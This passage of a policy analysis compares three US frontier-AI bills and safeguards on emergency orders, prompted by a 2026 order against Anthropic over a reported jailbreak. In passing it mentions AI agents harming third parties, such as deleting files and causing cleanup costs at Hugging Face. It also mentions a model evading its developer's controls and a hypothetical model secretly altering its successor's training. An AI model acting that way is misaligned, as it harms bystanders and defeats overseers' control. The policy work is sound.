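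He would respond by spreading power among several institutions. Civilian agencies such as CAISI would keep a role in testing, Congress would pass at least a modest law soon, and outside evaluators would become good enough that intelligence agencies couldn't claim to be the only experts. The evidence for his prediction is mixed. The government reversed both restrictions, but it kept the extra access and resources that Anthropic had promised, which fits his view that each overreaction has lasting effects.

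### Safeguards and the time they take

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers written for the purpose. It would evaluate risks through a standard process and have remedies proportionate to them. Congress could build in several safeguards, each preventing a different abuse.

The law could stop officials from using a safety power for other ends by requiring evidence that a model helps people cause mass casualties or disable vital services, well beyond what models already on sale allow. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have failed that test. Comparing a model with those already on sale might take a day or two. Congress can't list every danger in advance, so it could let officials act on an unlisted one for a few days while they ask for wider authority.

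Officials should give the company their specific reasons in writing with the order. Written reasons make it harder for them to invent a justification later, or to punish one company for something its rivals' models also do. Writing them should take only a few hours, because officials ought to know their reasons before they sign.

Graduated steps prevent officials from shutting down a product when a smaller measure would do. For a jailbreak like Amazon's, a government could proceed as follows:

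1. give the developer the evidence and a deadline for a fix;
2. require closer monitoring, or block the affected type of request;
3. limit the model to customers whose identity the developer has checked;
4. take the model offline.

In June the government went straight to a measure that produced the last of these, and the second was the eventual remedy. Trying each step in turn could waste days in a real emergency, so the law should let officials skip to a stronger step if they explain why a weaker one would fail.

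Separating those who test AI models from those who decide how to act on the results protects the evidence from political pressure. The commerce secretary now both signs export control orders and oversees CAISI. Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term and let the director report findings directly to Congress. A first assessment might take one to three days, but an emergency order could take effect in the meantime.

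A time limit keeps a temporary restriction from dragging on the way the 2014 gain-of-function pause did, and it doesn't delay the initial order. The limit should be short for a complete shutdown and longer for a mild restriction such as extra monitoring.

Fast court review prevents officials from keeping an unlawful order in force until striking it down would no longer matter. If the order stays in effect during review, the review does not delay the government's response. A judge could still mistakenly allow the release of a dangerous model, and few judges know much about AI, but courts can examine classified evidence in private and appoint technical advisers. For review to be effective, Congress would have to remove the export control exemption that shields these orders from it, and let judges decide a case even after the government withdraws the restriction. Another rule could treat a government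 request to hold back a model as an order if officials attach a threat to it.

Reports to Congress expose patterns of favouritism that no single company can see, such as one developer getting approval in a week while another waits a month. They take some staff time but needn't delay an order. Secret programmes have been opened up before. After the surveillance revelations of 2013, the Obama administration declassified many documents and appointed independent experts to review intelligence collection, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. Companies also began publishing figures on the government requests they received, and developers could do the same for requests to delay or restrict a model.

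An expiry date for the law itself makes Congress reconsider the power before a later government turns it to new uses. It adds no delay while the law is in force. But a divided Congress could let a necessary power lapse, or opponents could demand unrelated concessions in exchange for renewing it. Five years might be reasonable for the power to restrict models. Reporting requirements could last longer because they do less harm if misused.

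The table applies one possible set of deadlines to the Anthropic order.

| Safeguard | Deadline in June 2026 | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons, given with the order | 12 June | Anthropic had a letter without details and some verbal evidence |
| Independent tester's finding within 72 hours | 15 June | Officials had published none |
| Report to Congress within seven days | 19 June | Four House members had written to ask for the facts |
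| Court ruling within 14 days | 26 June | One customer had sued; the department partly lifted the order that day |
| Expiry after 21 days unless renewed | 3 July | The department had already lifted the order |

Expiry after 21 days would have changed nothing. The 72-hour finding would have mattered most, provided that the order lapsed if the tester found no serious danger. None of these deadlines would have stopped Lutnick from acting on the Friday evening, which partly answers people who expect catastrophe and worry that safeguards would make the tools useless. They could still fairly object that testers may need more than three days to understand a new danger. The law might therefore allow one extension if the tester asks for it, not the decider.

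### Regulatory capture

Limits on the government's power can also benefit the companies it regulates. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic's leaked draft bill set such a high standard for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. A large developer can afford to challenge every order in court, while a start-up may have to accept whatever officials demand. The trigger for such a power should therefore define the type of harm narrowly without requiring near-certainty that the harm will happen.

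Rasser argues that the June order was itself a form of capture, because the government acted on one company's claims about another without a trusted way to check them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, but it also develops its own models. Nothing suggests that it reported the flaw to harm a competitor. Still, without a standard process, another company could report a flaw for that reason, and a minister or secretary under pressure might act before anyone tested the claim. Rasser therefore thinks fear of capture is a reason to build an agency that can verify such claims.

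Large developers also gain when they write the standards. After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a system for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Governments badly need such a system, since there was no agreed measure of severity in June. The first criterion may count against the most advanced developer, because a jailbreak of its model is most likely to give attackers something existing tools don't. But the same companies could give low scores to weaknesses that are expensive for them to fix. A government agency should therefore set the final scale after hearing from smaller developers, security researchers and the customers whom an attack would harm.

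Government lists of approved users create another opportunity for favouritism. The organisations in the GPT-5.6 preview had the model for almost two weeks before everyone else, long enough for a software company to gain an advantage over its rivals. Publishing the selection criteria, and the names of approved users unless security requires withholding them, would make it harder to reward political allies or big customers.

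Money and staff can make the government dependent on AI companies even when everyone is honest. Anthropic has promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, along with its own specialists. An agency that relies on this help may hesitate to anger the company, which can withdraw it. A levy like the one for auditors could pay for the same computing power without that pressure. Officials could also be required to wait a year before joining a company they had overseen. A longer ban would protect independence better, but it would discourage some of the few people who understand frontier models from working for the government.

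## Three bills in Congress measured against the test

Congress could write such limits into any of the three frontier AI bills circulating in early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

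### What the bills would do

The table draws mainly on a comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators embedded in companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | The developer needs approval first | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
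| Internal use | Tests before internal deployment | Approval rule applies at release | No binding safety standards |
| Pace of research | CAISI can require limits on growth and minimum human oversight | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The July text of FRONTIER uses the same threshold as California's law, 10²⁶ operations, and also applies from the start of training, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill spares start-ups by tying coverage to substantial spending on AI research.

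Covered companies would publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and let outside organisations review them. SAFE would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule to recover the cost of cleaning up after OpenAI's agents.

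SAFE's sponsors promise due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but the announcement doesn't specify who would hear an appeal or when an order would lapse. Hashim and colleagues mention no appeal procedure or expiry date for any of the bills. SAFE's details may still change, since Beyer is asking experts to comment on its text.

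### How they fare on the five criteria

FRONTIER comes closest to what the Institute for Progress calls a low-regret measure. Its compute threshold limits the duties to a few developers, and none of them has to wait for approval of a model. If automated research proves harmless, companies will have paid for some paperwork and outside reviews, and the public will have lost little. The bill does worst at protecting cautious companies, because it sets no binding standards and a company that makes few commitments therefore runs little risk under it.

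MONITOR's approval rule has the advantage of treating careful and careless developers alike. But because it applies to every advanced model, dangerous or not, it does badly on two other criteria. It slows the spread of AI, and it is burdensome even if the risk is small. It also gives officials influence over every product launch, which a president could use to reward or punish companies.

Within the United States, SAFE's government standards would stop careless developers from gaining an advantage over careful ones. The liability rule would cover lesser harms as well as grave ones, including an agent deleting a stranger's files. But a developer pays only if its model harms someone, so the rule costs little if the danger is small. SAFE's authority to limit the growth of capabilities targets the research loop more directly than anything in the other bills, but officials could also misuse it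 more easily than any other provision.

All three bills would do little about a foreign developer that publishes its weights abroad. FRONTIER's July definition includes any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which seems to cover a Chinese company that sells to American customers, but an American who downloads the weights from a foreign server would be much harder to reach.

### Approval before release, or a power to block

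Under MONITOR, a developer cannot release a model until someone approves it, while under FRONTIER the developer can release it unless the government intervenes. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff or can't decide. Delay then keeps a safe model off the market under MONITOR and allows the release of a dangerous one under FRONTIER.

Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and testers need 30 days to identify it whether they start before or after release. An approval rule delays 20 models by 30 days each, or 600 model-days. A power to block models after release avoids that delay but leaves the dangerous model in use for 30 days. The approval rule is therefore better only if a day's use of the dangerous model does more than 20 times as much harm as a day's delay to an average model. If only one model in 200 is dangerous, it must do more than 200 times as much harm. The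 length of the review doesn't change these thresholds as long as it is the same under both rules.

This calculation assumes that the harm stops when the government blocks the model, which isn't true once the weights are public. Congress could therefore require approval before a developer publishes weights and rely on a power to block models in all other cases. Developers of open models could fairly object that this burdens them more than it burdens developers of closed models.

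SAFE falls between the other two bills. Government evaluators would test a model before the company deploys it, and the secretary could then block the release. Because the evaluators would already be inside the company, they could do much of the work during training and cause less delay. Maloy says the aim is to make companies "show they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use.

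An approval rule also needs a deadline, or officials could hold a model back by never deciding. Congress could make approval automatic if the regulator hasn't decided within, say, 30 days. People who expect catastrophe could fairly object that an overworked agency could then approve a dangerous model by missing the deadline.

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's present approach. A published test and a written decision would improve on that approach, even for people who dislike licensing.

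### The power to limit growth

SAFE would let CAISI require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The wording gives officials broad discretion. "Inputs" plainly includes compute, so CAISI could let a developer use 95% of the research chips it has now, or only 5%. If the newest model counts as an input to building the next one, CAISI could also use the same wording to impose a waiting period of two weeks or nine months. These tools have very different drawbacks, and the quoted language doesn't require evidence of danger before CAISI chooses one.

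It is also unclear who would set the numerical limits. If each developer sets its own and CAISI only enforces them, the limits will again favour the least cautious company. If CAISI sets them, a small office will control the speed of an industry in which investors have placed hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers would probably sue, because courts have grown reluctant to let agencies make decisions of such economic importance under vague laws.

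Limits on AI capabilities require a way to measure them, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed one. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not to cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI would be subject to the limits, and Sam Altman has endorsed the idea.

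Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the fragments that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. It is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely answers. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a floor that developers could not go below until monitoring research reached its milestone.

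Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to fake if the test text is secret. But different models divide text into fragments differently, so inspectors would have to convert the scores to a common unit. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit and still speed up the loop. Pachocki suggests using other measurements too, and hasn't said what the initial limit should be.

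Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. SAFE's growth clause partly supports his complaint, since it lets officials pace AI without specifying what they would pace. One reason to leave this open is that a fixed number in a statute would go out of date.

Congress could let CAISI set the numbers and still restrict how it uses them. For example, the law could require a published finding that human review of research had fallen below a set level, make CAISI try an oversight requirement before imposing a compute limit, and end each limit after 90 days unless new evidence supported it.

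### Eighteen months with little but halt orders

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028. At its recent pace, Anthropic would finish about 13 models between those dates.

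Some delay is reasonable, because a regulator that writes standards before hiring experts will write bad ones, and developers need time to prepare. But for a year and a half, the secretary could halt a model but would lack the embedded evaluators and reports needed to decide whether halting it was justified. The government was in much the same position in June 2026, when it relied on a warning from Amazon.

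A better timetable would introduce the simple duties first. Large developers already prepare incident reports and internal risk summaries for California, and could send copies to the federal government within a few months. Evaluators could start at the two or three largest companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI already host outsiders. Only the safety standards and the growth limits need close to 18 months.

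The safeguards on halt orders should start on the same day as the orders. Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That is a sensible trigger, but the official who applied it would also be in charge of the evaluators, because SAFE puts both in the Commerce Department. MONITOR and FRONTIER separate testers from deciders better because independent organisations would do the testing, though developers may be paying those organisations.

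Anthropic's draft bill goes much further to protect developers, including Anthropic itself. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge could grant the request only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other part of the government could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

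Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also considers Anthropic's draft weaker than FRONTIER, but he sees a respectable reason for it. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as calling FRONTIER's rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers the easiest for a president with a grudge against an AI company to abuse. Requiring a judge's permission beforehand prevents that abuse but causes delay. SAFE could instead allow the shutdown order immediately and have a judge review it within days, which would keep most of the protection without leaving a dangerous model running while lawyers prepare the case.

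### One unreleased model under three bills

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and doesn't plan to release it. Within two weeks, its researchers find that their work takes half as long with the model's help. Agents write 1,000 changes to the research code every day, and engineers read very few of them. The developer now expects to finish its next model by the end of April instead of the end of June.

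With SAFE fully in force, government evaluators would test the model before anyone used it inside the company. They might miss its effect on research at that stage, because the effect shows up only when people start working with the model. But they would still be at the company in mid-March and could look at the logs. The secretary would have weak grounds for blocking the model, since faster research is not by itself unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could instead require people to examine, say, 20% of the changes, which would take five engineers if each can properly check 40 a day. Checking all the changes would take 25 engineers. A company of this size could probably afford that, though it might slow the project if the agents' output kept growing.

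That response would be proportionate because it would restore some human control without taking away a model that might also be helping to develop medicines. If the evaluators then found that the model was secretly changing its successor's training, CAISI could tighten the limits or the secretary could halt the work.

Under MONITOR's approval rule, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the company wouldn't need permission because it isn't releasing the model. It could use the model through April to build the successor, then seek approval only for the successor. The rule is the strictest control on products in any of the bills, but it would apply too late to affect this use.

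FRONTIER would already cover the company, because it applies from the start of training. The company's risk plan might mention automated research, and an independent verifier might notice that people had stopped reading the code. But a useful model that has hurt nobody is not obviously a safety incident, and there would be no federal standard for human review. The government could block the model only by treating it as dangerous. Bullock judged the July version's rulemaking power very strong, so the regulator might later fill this gap with a rule.

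If the same events happened during SAFE's 18-month delay, the evaluators probably wouldn't be there. An employee might alert the Commerce Department in April. The secretary could then only issue a halt order, which requires a serious and immediate danger, or do nothing.

The much narrower Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act targets exactly this kind of case. It would direct CAISI to track how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office presents the bill as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier". Monitoring alone wouldn't slow the developer down, but it would be an inexpensive way to cover the first 18 months of SAFE.

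### Two regulators for one developer

FRONTIER changed most in its treatment of state law. Section 9(b) of the July bill would have barred states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trahan's revision of 19 November would preserve state laws that are more protective. SAFE's sponsors likewise describe their proposal as a minimum standard that states can exceed.

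A floor preserves protection if Congress passes a weak law or a president refuses to enforce it. It also lets states try stricter tools. The day before Trahan's revision, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are only proposals, but a federal law without preemption could allow California to adopt them.

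OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a shutdown order from California could affect their customers everywhere. Any safeguards that Congress attached to federal orders would not apply to it. Two growth limits, measured in different ways, would be worse than either alone. States can more easily share the work of testing and incident reporting, where a second regulator may notice what the first one missed. Congress could set common rules for shutdowns and leave testing and incident reporting open to the states.

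### Supporters and opponents

Schiff doesn't trust voluntary promises. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him blaming "too much profit motive" and a global collective action problem. His September piece, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), praises the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is among the most pessimistic about controlling AI, gave the July version of FRONTIER cautious praise, calling it a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

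Others think no regulator is enough. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, and safety experts quoted by Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) think even Amodei's speed limit wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. To them, SAFE's growth clause is too weak because CAISI isn't required to use it.

The Trump White House has opposed even modest rules from the president's own party. In February it told the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, which it called "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

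Some Republicans would accept federal rules in exchange for a single national standard. Obernolte's office promoted the July FRONTIER bill partly on that basis, so Trahan's revision removes one reason for those Republicans to support it. State legislators have resisted such an exchange. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act, the longer draft that FRONTIER came from.

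### Prospects of passage

Congress can move quickly at the start of the process. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks between that draft and FRONTIER's introduction on 23 July. The bill then went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January expires with the present Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

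SAFE is the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not joined her revised bill. Even in the new Senate, any of the bills would need several Republican votes to pass and many more to override a veto.

There is some common ground. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A separate Senate effort by the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar seemed far from a deal in October.

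More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report. But Democrats disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on one.

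Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a Swedish summary of New York Times reporting, describes a growing willingness in both parties to regulate AI. But Van Hollen compared the Senate's pace to a glacier's and the risks of AI to a torrent.
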